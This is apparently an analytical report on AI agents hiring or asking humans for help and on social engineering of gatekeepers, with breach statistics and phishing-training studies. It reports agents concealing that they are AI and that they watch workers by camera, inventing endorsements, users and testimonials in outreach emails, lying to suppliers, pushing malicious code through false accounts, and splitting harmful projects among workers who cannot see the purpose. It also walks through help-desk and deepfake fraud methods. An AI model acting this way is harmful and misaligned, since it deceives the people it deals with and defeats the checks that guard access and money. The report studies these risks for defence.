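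Visitors coached the agents through CAPTCHAs, and one offered to phone a library that might host the event. The agents had no budget, although OpenAI's o3 had made one up, and a venue they negotiated with cost $7,500. Twenty-three people met in a park, hosted by a volunteer who had answered a tweet. None of the helpers were paid, and the agents got their help mostly by asking openly.

### Agents with a company behind them

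Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI agents run real businesses to find out how they fail, removes most of these obstacles in advance. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs signed the lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Claw Times, citing the company's blog, adds that Luna uploaded the business's articles of incorporation when it advertised for staff, so the job sites were dealing with a registered company.

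With those resources, Luna had little trouble hiring people. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them afterwards and left a review, according to Andon Labs' account quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Luna also hired two full-time shop workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

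Luna was much worse at checking the work. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so it gave warnings and arranged training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out.

A similar agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the agent arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. The permits and contracts were presumably in a company's name.

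Earning money has been harder for agents than spending it. Luna's shop has made sales but no profit. By August 2025, agents running seven vending machines in company offices had made more than $14,000 in sales, before costs, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Human staff would restock the machines for a fee. The Next Web reports that an agent in a related project with Anthropic lost money at first, but that its loss-making weeks largely stopped once it had a better model and better tools. An agent with a working business and people to stock its shelves can apparently cover its costs, but that is much less than building a business from nothing.

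### When the truth would cost the agent its help

Another Andon Labs agent, Bengt, hired a man named Vadim to assemble a gym. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* reports that Bengt gave instructions by phone, watched the work through a camera and paid ten times the minimum wage. Bengt did not tell Vadim that it was an AI or that it was watching him. Vadim had already guessed that the caller was an AI because it "sounded like a bot", and he had no complaints about the job.

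Vadim would probably have accepted the work even if Bengt had said it was an AI, so hiding this gained it little. Not disclosing the camera was more serious, because many people would want to know that their employer is watching them. Andon Labs says it will make sure the agent discloses both next time.

Luna had a clearer reason to stay silent about being an AI. It interviewed applicants by phone, offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and did not always disclose what it was unless someone asked. It explained that saying it was an AI in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna may have been wrong about that, but if it was right, some people applied who would have stayed away had they known.

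An honest agent with money can buy any help that people are willing to sell to an AI for the agent's real purpose. Deception can get it more help when people object to working for an AI, would object to the agent's purpose if they knew it, or have no right to sell what the agent wants. For example, a help-desk worker cannot legitimately sell a colleague's password, so money won't get the agent that password unless the worker takes bribes.

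Agents with money may still lie to get a better deal. In an earlier vending-machine simulation that Daily Sabah describes, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage. It also promised customers refunds that it never paid.

### Asking for donations and free labor

In the AI Village's first project, in 2025, agents spent about two hours a day for 30 days raising money for charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The campaign's post, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists 17 supporters for the first charity, nine for the second, and a combined goal of $7,000. The amount raised averages about $76 per supporter.

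The agents collected the money through pages on the donation site JustGiving, so they did not need a bank account. AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* reports that Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot, and that by the last day the agents could not use either of their Twitter accounts. The public could watch the agents work, so most donors probably knew that they were giving at the request of an AI.

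A second campaign in 2026 used much newer models and raised about a quarter as much money. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a summary that was written by a Claude model and may contain errors, gives the total as $510 from 17 donors. One supporter did a lot of unpaid work, such as reporting broken links, suggesting that the agents build a game, and telling GPT-5.4 that it was able to open a YouTube channel. The supporter also objected that using a thank-you letter generator was close to lying, because the letters did not come from the agents.

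The novelty had probably worn off, and partway through the campaign the staff introduced a tool that made agents get approval before contacting strangers, so the result doesn't show that newer models are worse fundraisers. It does suggest that persuasive ability was not the main limit. In the trial where Claude raised more than professional canvassers, every participant had agreed to a conversation, whereas the Village agents had to find people willing to listen and depended heavily on those who came across them by chance.

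The agents had the same problem when they recruited volunteers to clean up parks in New York and San Francisco. Their formal requests for human helpers got no replies, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, another AI-written summary. Thirteen volunteers signed up in other ways. One of them, Alice, publicized the project, brought her own group and cleaned a park in Philadelphia without being asked. Meanwhile, the agents had published an address for the New York park that was three miles from it.

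### False claims in ordinary outreach

Some of the Village's agents also made false claims to strangers without being asked to. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote a benefits eligibility checker and a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements.

Only one charity, Heifer International, replied about the tool, and it declined twice. One agent told the others that the reply counted as "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the agents exaggerated the reply until they were claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world. For the game, the agents invented users, engagement figures and testimonials from teachers.

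Tekofsky found no agent that stated an intention to lie in its reasoning. One agent may have misread Heifer's reply, and the error may have grown as other agents repeated it. That would explain some of the claims about the tool but not the invented users of the game. In its reasoning about those users, one model wrote only that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance". The false statements served the agents' task, so they count as unprompted deception whether or not the agents intended to lie.

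These agents had harmless goals and no hacking task. The Mythos 5 run that targeted a software maintainer was far more calculated, but careless exaggeration may be much more common. Exaggeration also varied between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, all truthful, while GPT-5 sent seven that included made-up endorsements.

The emails achieved very little. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. A recipient could have checked the main claim by asking Heifer. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

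### A marketplace for hiring people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search workers' profiles, post jobs and pay people through software instead of the site's web pages. More than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to the platform's own figures reported in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

Far fewer people have found work there. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs that were publicly visible on February 20. The typical job had 29 applicants and offered $25 per worker, but employers had filled very few of the places. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. Employers can therefore sometimes get small tasks done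 for free by making them part of the application.

About a third of the jobs, 99 of the 303, arrived through the software channels, and some accounts posted faster than a person plausibly could by hand. But people can automate their own posting, so this doesn't show that an AI decided to hire someone. heise online's *Rent a human* notes that humans write some of the requests and that some are nonsense, while JURIST says a company or developer is usually behind the agent. The account that most suggests an AI was hiring on its own is "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, which posted seven software and design jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar think such an assistant could outsource work without its user's knowledge, but they could not rule out that a person was directing this one.

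Workers had no reliable way to tell whether an employer was human. The site labeled the employer "human" on 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 posted through software. That label was the default for those 99 jobs, according to Mehta and Deshkumar, so employers did not necessarily choose it to mislead anyone.

Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for abuse and found requests to create email accounts in bulk, impersonate someone in job interviews and help with login codes. They wrote seven simple screening rules, including one that flags jobs that move the conversation to another messaging service. The rules flagged 52 jobs, 51 of which the researchers had judged security-relevant. The platform appeared to do no such screening at the time.

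The rules would probably do worse in practice, because the researchers tested them on the same jobs they had already studied and labeled, and a careful employer could reword a request to evade them. The researchers' definition of abuse is broad enough to include a request to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The breakdown by type of abuse covers only about 35 jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the 51. The problem also predates AI employers. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelancing site.

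### Helpers who cannot see the purpose

The library request shows why screening single jobs is difficult. Anyone might want to know when a library opens, and the worker who makes the call cannot tell what the answer is for. An agent could split a harmful project into several such tasks and give each to a different person. Mehta and Deshkumar sketch a scheme in which one worker creates accounts and another represents those accounts in professional settings, and neither knows the other exists. They assembled this scenario from separate jobs and did not observe anyone carrying it out.

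An AI agent that splits a job among several workers may not need to lie to them. It can describe each task accurately and leave out the purpose, as many honest employers do. But the workers might well have refused if they had known what they were contributing to, so they have still been tricked. Training a model never to say anything false would not prevent this.

The marketplace can notice a pattern across an employer's jobs more easily than any worker can, because it can compare all of them. This would take some effort on RentAHuman, where one account had posted jobs under three names. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that the site label employers accurately, limit how fast an account can post, and require a person to approve high-risk jobs. If an employer spread its jobs over several marketplaces, each marketplace would have only some of them to compare.

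Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must generally verify a new customer's identity, but an agent, or a criminal using one, can also pay somebody who has the documents to open an account. One job on RentAHuman offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. Other jobs paid $3 to $5 for signing up to cryptocurrency exchanges that require identity checks. These checks establish that a real person opened the account, but if that person then hands it over, the firm can find out only from how the account is used.

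## How people who guard access and money have been deceived

An AI agent that tries to deceive a gatekeeper faces the same people human criminals have deceived for years. Those criminals have succeeded when an organization had no check where it needed one, when staff skipped the check, or when the criminals passed it using information that outsiders can obtain.

Ordinary employees are gatekeepers too, as help-desk workers, payments clerks and maintainers are. They guard only their own accounts, but any of them can type a password into the wrong page or approve a login that someone else started.

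### The Clorox help desk

In August 2023, hackers got into the network of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, after phoning its help desk and asking for passwords. Cognizant, an IT services company, ran the desk. Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025, and most public details of the calls come from that complaint, which gives only Clorox's side.

According to Clorox's complaint, as reported in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), help-desk workers were supposed to send employees who asked for a new password to MyID, Clorox's own tool for verifying identity and resetting passwords. If MyID was not available, they had to ask for the employee's MyID user name and the name of the employee's manager. After the reset, they had to email both the employee and the manager.

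Clorox says the workers handed out new passwords without verifying anything. In one recorded call, the hacker said, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect", and the worker offered to provide one. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, the partial transcripts in the lawsuit include no questions about an employee number or a manager's name.

The workers also reset the caller's multi-factor authentication, according to SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack*. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, so that someone who has only the password can't log in. But here the same help desk could reset both the password and the second proof.

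If Clorox is right, the workers skipped a check required by written procedure. Clorox had asked about this beforehand. According to a passage of the complaint quoted by CISO2CISO, the head of the help desk confirmed that work on the password procedures was complete and commented, "Educated the team". Clorox apparently relied on such assurances, which could not show what workers did on the phone.

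Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's internal security "inept". In the quoted statement, Cognizant did not say whether its workers had checked the caller's identity. Both companies could be partly right, since the help desk may have been careless and Clorox's network may also have been badly protected.

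Clorox is claiming $380 million, of which about $49 million is for repairing the damage and most of the rest is for business it lost while it could not ship products to shops. It also accuses Cognizant of slowing the recovery, for example by failing to deactivate certain accounts, so even Clorox does not attribute the full $380 million to the password resets alone.

In March 2026, a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the lawsuit continue, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The original lawsuit also alleged breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and gross negligence, TechRadar reported in *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. The ruling does not establish that the remaining claims are true.

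Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist who was not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgment would require the full transcripts. She said that if the hackers only had to ask, this was negligence and not social engineering. The caller did use a pretext, though a very thin one, by posing as an employee. Reynolds also said the ease of the calls did not mean the hackers lacked skill, because they "just tried what typically works".

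### Employees who complete the check for the caller

Even a company with a strict help desk can be breached through anyone else who can log in. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, describes a wave of phone calls by groups that extort companies under the name ShinyHunters. Mandiant says the callers got employees to reveal their login details on pages that carried their own company's branding. The groups then registered their own devices as the second proof of identity and stole data from the company's online software, without exploiting a flaw in any product.

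*Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a call works, based on a study of a separate group that borrowed the ShinyHunters name at least once. The caller claims to be from the IT department and says the employee must update their login. The employee enters a password on a fake page, and the criminals immediately use it on the real one. When the real page asks for a code or an approval, the employee provides it, believing this is part of the update.

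In these cases, the login system required two proofs of identity, and the right employee supplied both. This showed that the employee had taken part, but not that they understood what they were approving.

Companies have procedures for help desks to verify employees, but an employee who gets a call from someone claiming to be from the IT department often has no routine way to verify the caller. Larsen and colleagues add that the callers often rang people's personal mobile phones, which kept the conversation away from the company's usual support channels and security tools.

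The ShinyHunters groups also hold employee numbers, Social Security numbers and managers' names from earlier thefts, and Mandiant warns that they may use these to answer a help desk's questions. A prepared caller might also have passed the fallback check in Clorox's procedure, which required a manager's name and a user name. The only remaining safeguard would then have been the emails to the employee and the manager, which would have arrived after the reset.

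### The Arup video call

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It asked for secret payments, and the employee suspected phishing. But after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, the employee made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million ($25 million).

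Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. They believed the fraudsters had used AI to create the faces and voices from existing recordings of the real people. The fake colleagues mostly gave instructions and hardly interacted with the employee, so the software did not have to hold a convincing conversation. Arup said the fraudsters had not broken into its systems.

The employee's first reaction was correct, but the video call overcame it. The call served as an identity check, which the fraudsters had arranged themselves and passed with faces and voices they could copy from recordings. There was no out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. By the time the employee contacted head office and discovered the fraud, the money had gone.

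Public accounts do not make clear whether Arup required a second person to approve payments of this size. If it did, the second person may have relied on the first person's description of the call.

### The xz Utils maintainer

The xz Utils backdoor took far longer to prepare. Lasse Collin had maintained this compression tool for years, largely alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. In 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow and urged Collin to hand over the project. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby.

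He gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan could approve changes and publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, hidden code that would have given its maker control of many computers running Linux. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it a month later while investigating why some logins took half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few computers in everyday use.

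Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan, or proven that the same person or group controlled the complaining accounts. Many researchers suspect so because those accounts had almost no other history and soon disappeared.

The project did not check who its contributors were, which is normal for volunteer software. It relied on a maintainer to review the code, and that stopped being a safeguard once the deceiver became a maintainer. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, and nobody routinely compared the two.

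Collin reasonably judged Jia Tan by about two years of good work. Only the purpose of that work was false, and Collin had no way to check it. The complaints also made the offer of help more welcome, since accepting it would reduce his workload and satisfy his critics.

### What an AI agent would have to supply

The four kinds of deception make very different demands on the deceiver, and AI systems have already met some of them in tests.

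| Case | What the deceivers supplied | Closest result for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Clorox | Phone calls and a claim to be an employee | An AI caller got a fictional password from 35 of 80 people playing secretaries |
| ShinyHunters-branded calls | Phone calls, a false login page and fast use of what the employee entered | AI callers have obtained fictional information, but no published test appears to cover the whole process |
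| Arup | A video call with several familiar faces | AI made the faces and voices in the fraud itself, under human direction |
| xz Utils | Over two years of useful code, and probably several false accounts | Claude Mythos 5 used false accounts to push malicious code in AISI's July 2026 test, and failed |

An agent that turns to deception on its own will most likely do so in a situation like the one at Clorox. A stuck agent may well need a password reset, and it can ask for one with a single call or message. If the worker handling the request doesn't check who is asking, the agent barely needs to be persuasive.

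The other cases need more preparation, which has probably protected many organizations so far. The group that Larsen and colleagues studied hired people to make its calls. AI callers would remove most of that expense, since each AI call in the vishing experiment cost well under a dollar.

For maintainers, the bigger change may be that a long record of good work is now weaker evidence of sincerity. It used to be fairly good evidence, because two years of skilled programming is a lot of work to do for access to one project. AI agents can now write useful fixes for many projects at once, though nobody has shown that an agent can keep up a single false identity for two years. Mythos 5 tried to get its code accepted within a day and a half, with no previous record.

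### How many breaches involve deception

The cases above became well known because they did, or could have done, enormous damage, so they are poor evidence of how common such deception is. Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, the telecommunications company's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. It defines a breach as a confirmed case of someone obtaining data without permission, so a fraudulent payment, like the ones at Arup, does not necessarily count.

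| What Verizon measured | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| People contributed unintentionally | 62% |
| Social engineering was the main pattern | 16% |
| Began with a flaw in software | 31% |
| Began with phishing | 16% |
| Began with a stolen or misused password | 13% |
| Began with live deception, such as a phone call | 6% |

The 62% covers unintentional contributions to breaches in general, not only cases in which someone was fooled, so an employee who sends a file to the wrong address presumably counts too. The figure was 60% a year earlier, a difference Verizon considers too small to analyze.

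The 16% for social engineering is closer to the relevant figure but probably too low. Verizon sorts breaches by their overall pattern, so some that began with a deceived employee are counted in its largest category, more complex intrusions, which includes most ransomware attacks. The shares of breaches that began with phishing and with live deception add up to about 22%. Those shares exclude breaches caused by insiders' mistakes or misuse, so the share of all breaches would be slightly lower.

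Most breaches begin without anyone being tricked, and software flaws are now the most common starting point, so an organization whose help desk is hard to fool could still be easy to break into.

Verizon also collects results from simulated attacks that companies run on their own staff. In the median email campaign, 1.4% of recipients clicked, compared with about 2% for lures sent by phone, including texts and calls. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) correctly describes the phone figure as 40% higher, a difference of only about six people in every thousand.

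The comparison also uses 8,395 email campaigns but only 35 phone campaigns. The companies that ran the phone campaigns may have had unusual staff or used unusually good lures. Verizon acknowledges the small sample and hopes to collect more data. For now, the result is a reason to test staff by phone, but it is weak evidence of how much more dangerous phone calls are than emails.

Both medians are far below the roughly 10% click rate for AI-tailored emails in Braunschweig, probably because most company simulations send everyone much the same message.

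### What businesses lose

Payment fraud is easier to see in complaints to the police. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online crime. One category is business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked accounts or false identities to get unauthorized money transfers.

| 2025 complaints | Number | Reported losses |
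|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Both | 135 | $30 million |

Business email compromise made up about 2.5% of complaints and 15% of losses, with an average loss of roughly $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost more in total. This explains why criminals put effort into deceiving payments clerks, and why a low success rate could still be profitable.

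The category includes more than deceiving clerks, because some of the criminals first hacked a real email account and sent the clerk a request from the correct address. A clerk who checked only the address would have found nothing wrong because, as at Arup, the criminals controlled the channel used for the check.

### Why victims' reports miss AI

The FBI labeled only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise as AI-related, or about one in 180. The true share is probably much higher, because the FBI applies the label if a complaint refers to AI, and victims can only report what they noticed. A clerk who pays a false invoice may have no way to notice, since a well-written email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The study of scam-call recordings found that voices are not much more revealing.

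Even investigators have little evidence to tell them whether a person or a model wrote an email. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people wrote some of the extortion group's later emails, because those emails contained mistakes. That is a reasonable guess, but a lack of mistakes would not show that a model wrote them.

The 135 AI-related complaints about business email compromise report an average loss of about $224,000, nearly twice the average for the category as a whole. This may be because companies investigate their largest losses more thoroughly and so discover that AI was involved. A few very large cases could also explain the difference.

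The FBI breaks AI-related complaints down by type of crime, but the types it lists account for about 13,500 of the 22,364. Some of the rest may also concern business email compromise.

The FBI argues that many victims do not realize how far AI was involved. It points out that AI-related investment fraud came to $632 million, while all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion. This is plausible, but the figures don't prove it, because they would be the same if most of the fraud had involved no AI.

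The label can also include scams that didn't use AI. Someone who put money into a fake AI trading program would mention AI, even if humans wrote every message. Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of AI-related losses, so this overcounting could inflate the $893 million considerably. It is less of a problem for business email compromise, where victims have little reason to mention AI unless they suspect the criminals used it.

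The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the group seems to have applied the same multiplier to each. This adjustment allows for victims who never complain to the FBI, but not for those who complain without knowing that AI was involved.

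Evidence from the attackers' side does not depend on what victims noticed. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had researched or used AI help for 15 techniques, and some for as many as 40 or 50. This confirms that criminals use AI widely, but it does not show in what share of breaches AI made a difference.

None of these sources distinguishes AI used by criminals from AI agents that deceive on their own initiative, and victims can rarely tell which one deceived them. The FBI began recording AI-related complaints only in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

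### Why successful frauds give no success rate

Public fraud cases, like METR's catalogue of incidents, cannot be used to calculate a rate, because they leave out the attempts that failed. Suppose journalists report 20 help-desk intrusions in a year. The same 20 reports would appear whether criminals had made 40 attempts and succeeded in half of them, or had made 20,000 and succeeded in one in a thousand.

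Clorox's complaint describes several calls that worked, but nobody has published how many other companies the same hackers phoned that month, or how often workers refused. Larsen and colleagues say that the group they describe targeted dozens of organizations, some of which it may not have got into. Reynolds's remark that the hackers tried "what typically works" suggests that such calls succeed fairly often, but it is an expert's impression, not a count.

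The known successes are also unrepresentative. Arup and Clorox lost so much that the frauds were hard to keep quiet, and Freund found the xz backdoor partly by luck. Smaller losses may never become public, and undiscovered deceptions are not counted at all. Public cases therefore probably overstate the typical damage and understate how many deceptions succeed.

Combining the Verizon and FBI data does not show how often business email compromise succeeds either. The email filters in Verizon's data blocked about 3.7 billion attacks, of which roughly 3%, or about 110 million, resembled business email compromise. The FBI's 24,768 complaints are a tiny fraction of that number, but this doesn't mean that almost every attempt fails, because the blocked emails never reached a clerk and the complaints come from attempts that did. The two numbers also cover different companies and countries.

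Calculating how often deceptive requests succeed requires knowing how many reached a gatekeeper. Help desks could estimate that number from their own records, but only if workers write down the requests they refuse and someone later checks a sample of the requests they grant.

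## What training and warnings achieve

Most organizations try to protect themselves by teaching staff to recognize deception, typically with a yearly online security course and simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link in a simulated email sees a short lesson. Researchers call this embedded training because it comes at the moment of the mistake.

### The San Diego trial

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues evaluated phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical center. The medical center randomly divided more than 19,500 employees into five groups. Each month for eight months in 2023, it sent every employee one of ten simulated phishing emails. In one group, employees who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw either a page of tips or a question-and-answer exercise, in a general version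 or one adapted to the email they had fallen for.

Every employee had to take the yearly course, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison. They instead looked at how long ago each person had taken it, since earlier research suggests that such knowledge fades within months. They found no significant relation between the time since training and clicking. The odds of a click fell by about 0.2% with each month that passed, whereas fading knowledge would have raised them. The comparison can't rule out a benefit that never fades, but if the benefit never faded, there would be little reason to repeat the course every year.

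Embedded training did help slightly. Averaged across the ten emails, about 14% of the untrained group clicked and about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, as five of the ten show:

| Subject of the email | Click rate without training | Click rates in the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
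| Enrollment in benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Across all recipients, click rates ranged from 1.8% for the Outlook message to 30.8% for the one about vacation. A better story can therefore raise the click rate much more than the training lowers it. Because rates vary this much between emails, an organization also can't judge its training by its click rate over time. A drop might only mean that the latest email was easier to spot.

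The effect is small partly because embedded training reaches only people who click. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had done so at least once, so many who passed the early tests went on to click later.

Employees who reached a lesson mostly ignored it. They closed 37% to 51% of lessons immediately, depending on the type, though browser settings that block the timer may account for some of the visits recorded as zero seconds. More than three-quarters of visits lasted less than a minute, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons.

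### Does finishing a lesson help?

Employees who had completed at least one interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who had seen one without completing it. This doesn't show that organizations should make everyone finish, because the medical center assigned the lessons randomly, but employees decided whether to finish them. Conscientious people may be more likely both to complete a lesson and to look carefully at their email, so the lesson itself may have had no effect.

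Ho and colleagues point out that employees who completed the page of tips clicked no less often than those who didn't. If conscientiousness explained everything, they should have clicked less. This argument is reasonable, but the two kinds of lesson took different amounts of effort to complete. Employees completed the page of tips by pressing a button at the bottom, whereas the exercise required an answer to every question, and fewer people completed it. Those who did may have been unusually careful. Ho and colleagues accept that the question is open. An experiment could settle it by requiring a randomly chosen group of employees to finish the exercise.

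Even if the lesson caused the entire 19% reduction and had the same effect on everyone, it would only lower a click rate of 12% to about 10%.

### Lessons and reminders

An earlier trial found that embedded training made employees more susceptible to phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each one eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the half without training. The gap in dangerous actions was wider, at 2,730 compared with 2,155.

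A false sense of security may explain this. In a survey after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, though, and not all of them had seen the page.

A later experiment tried to separate the effect of a lesson's content from the effect of being reminded that phishing exists. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who entered a password got a lesson. Others got only a message, copied to their manager, saying that another failure would mean mandatory training, and a control group got nothing. Among people who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those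 who got the lesson and 1.5% of those who got the message.

The message worked about as well as the lesson, so Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder. But those percentages represent only ten people, one person and two people. The message also reduced the share of people who fell for exactly two emails from 24% to 14%, while the lesson barely changed it. That supports their conclusion, although the message may also have worked as a threat. If the reminder wears off, that would also help explain why training looked useful over six weeks but not over 15 months.

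In the six-week experiment, neither mandatory training after a second failure nor the promise of a box of chocolates for reporting a test email brought significant improvement. Cybersecurity Dive, a news site that reviewed more than a dozen studies, describes a 2019 experiment at an American healthcare organization in which employees who had clicked on at least five test emails had to take a course. They remained more likely to click than their colleagues.

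A broader review found that security training improves knowledge and attitudes, but the review alone doesn't settle whether training changes behavior. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies and expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from each other. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by 1.02 standard deviations, which is a large effect. For behavior the estimate was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. Prümmer and colleagues read this as a clear failure to change behavior, but the interval includes worthwhile improvements as well as zero.

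In *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2025), 480 people sorted emails as phishing or legitimate before and after a lesson written by a language model. They sorted more accurately after the lesson, and an 18-minute lesson worked slightly better than a nine-minute one. Adapting the lesson to each person's personality made no measurable difference. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, and the researchers tested them right after the lesson. The experiment therefore shows that AI can produce teaching material cheaply, but not that employees would click on fewer phishing links at work.

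### Programs with better results

Some organizations report much larger improvements. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 companies with a common owner and about 1,300 employees. Anyone who fell for a monthly test email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The emails' success rate dropped from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last quarter of the year.

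Tóth and colleagues describe no untrained group, and the success rates of their 31 emails ranged from zero to 36%. Some of the decline could therefore come from the choice of emails, as the San Diego results suggest. They also report that about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again, and treat this as a 70% reduction in risk. But the emails succeeded only 5.1% of the time on average. At that rate, an untrained person who received five more emails would have about a 77% chance of not falling for any of them.

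New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures, which is better evidence in the program's favor. Training may explain the difference, but newcomers may also fail more often because they don't yet know what a normal message from the personnel department looks like.

The design of the lesson may also matter. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analyzed 17 test-email campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. After adjusting for lasting differences between people, they estimate that clicking and then receiving the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that repeat clicking mostly reflects those lasting differences, which holds at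 the lower end of that range but not the upper.

The increase almost disappeared after lessons that appealed to emotion and urged people to report suspicious emails. It was slightly larger after lessons that marked the warning signs in the email. Each campaign had only one lesson page, so the page's effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign. The result is a good reason to test such pages in a randomized trial.

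### Warnings on the message itself

A warning attached to a suspicious email worked far better than any lesson. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues randomly assigned employees to three groups of about the same size, which saw a one-sentence warning above each simulated email, a detailed warning that gave reasons, or no warning. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for the short warning and 1,289 for the detailed one. The short warning thus cut clicks by 64%, and giving reasons added no significant benefit.

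Timing probably explains much of the difference, because the warning appears while the person is deciding. People in the ViKing phone experiment also disclosed much less when they had just heard a strong warning.

The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The company put these warnings only on its own simulated phishing emails, so they were always right. Real warnings also appear on genuine emails, and people may learn to ignore them. Software also has to detect something suspicious before it can show a warning, and the Braunschweig filter missed almost every test email. The detailed warnings listed reasons such as a sender's name that did not match the address, or a link that did not lead where it claimed to. Software can check these even when the email is well written, although a message from a colleague's hacked account would have the right address.

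### Employees who raise the alarm

Employees who report a phishing message help the security team protect everyone else, but click rates don't measure this. The company in the 15-month trial gave its staff a reporting button. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate from these figures that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between eight and 25 would report it, and one report would probably arrive within five minutes.

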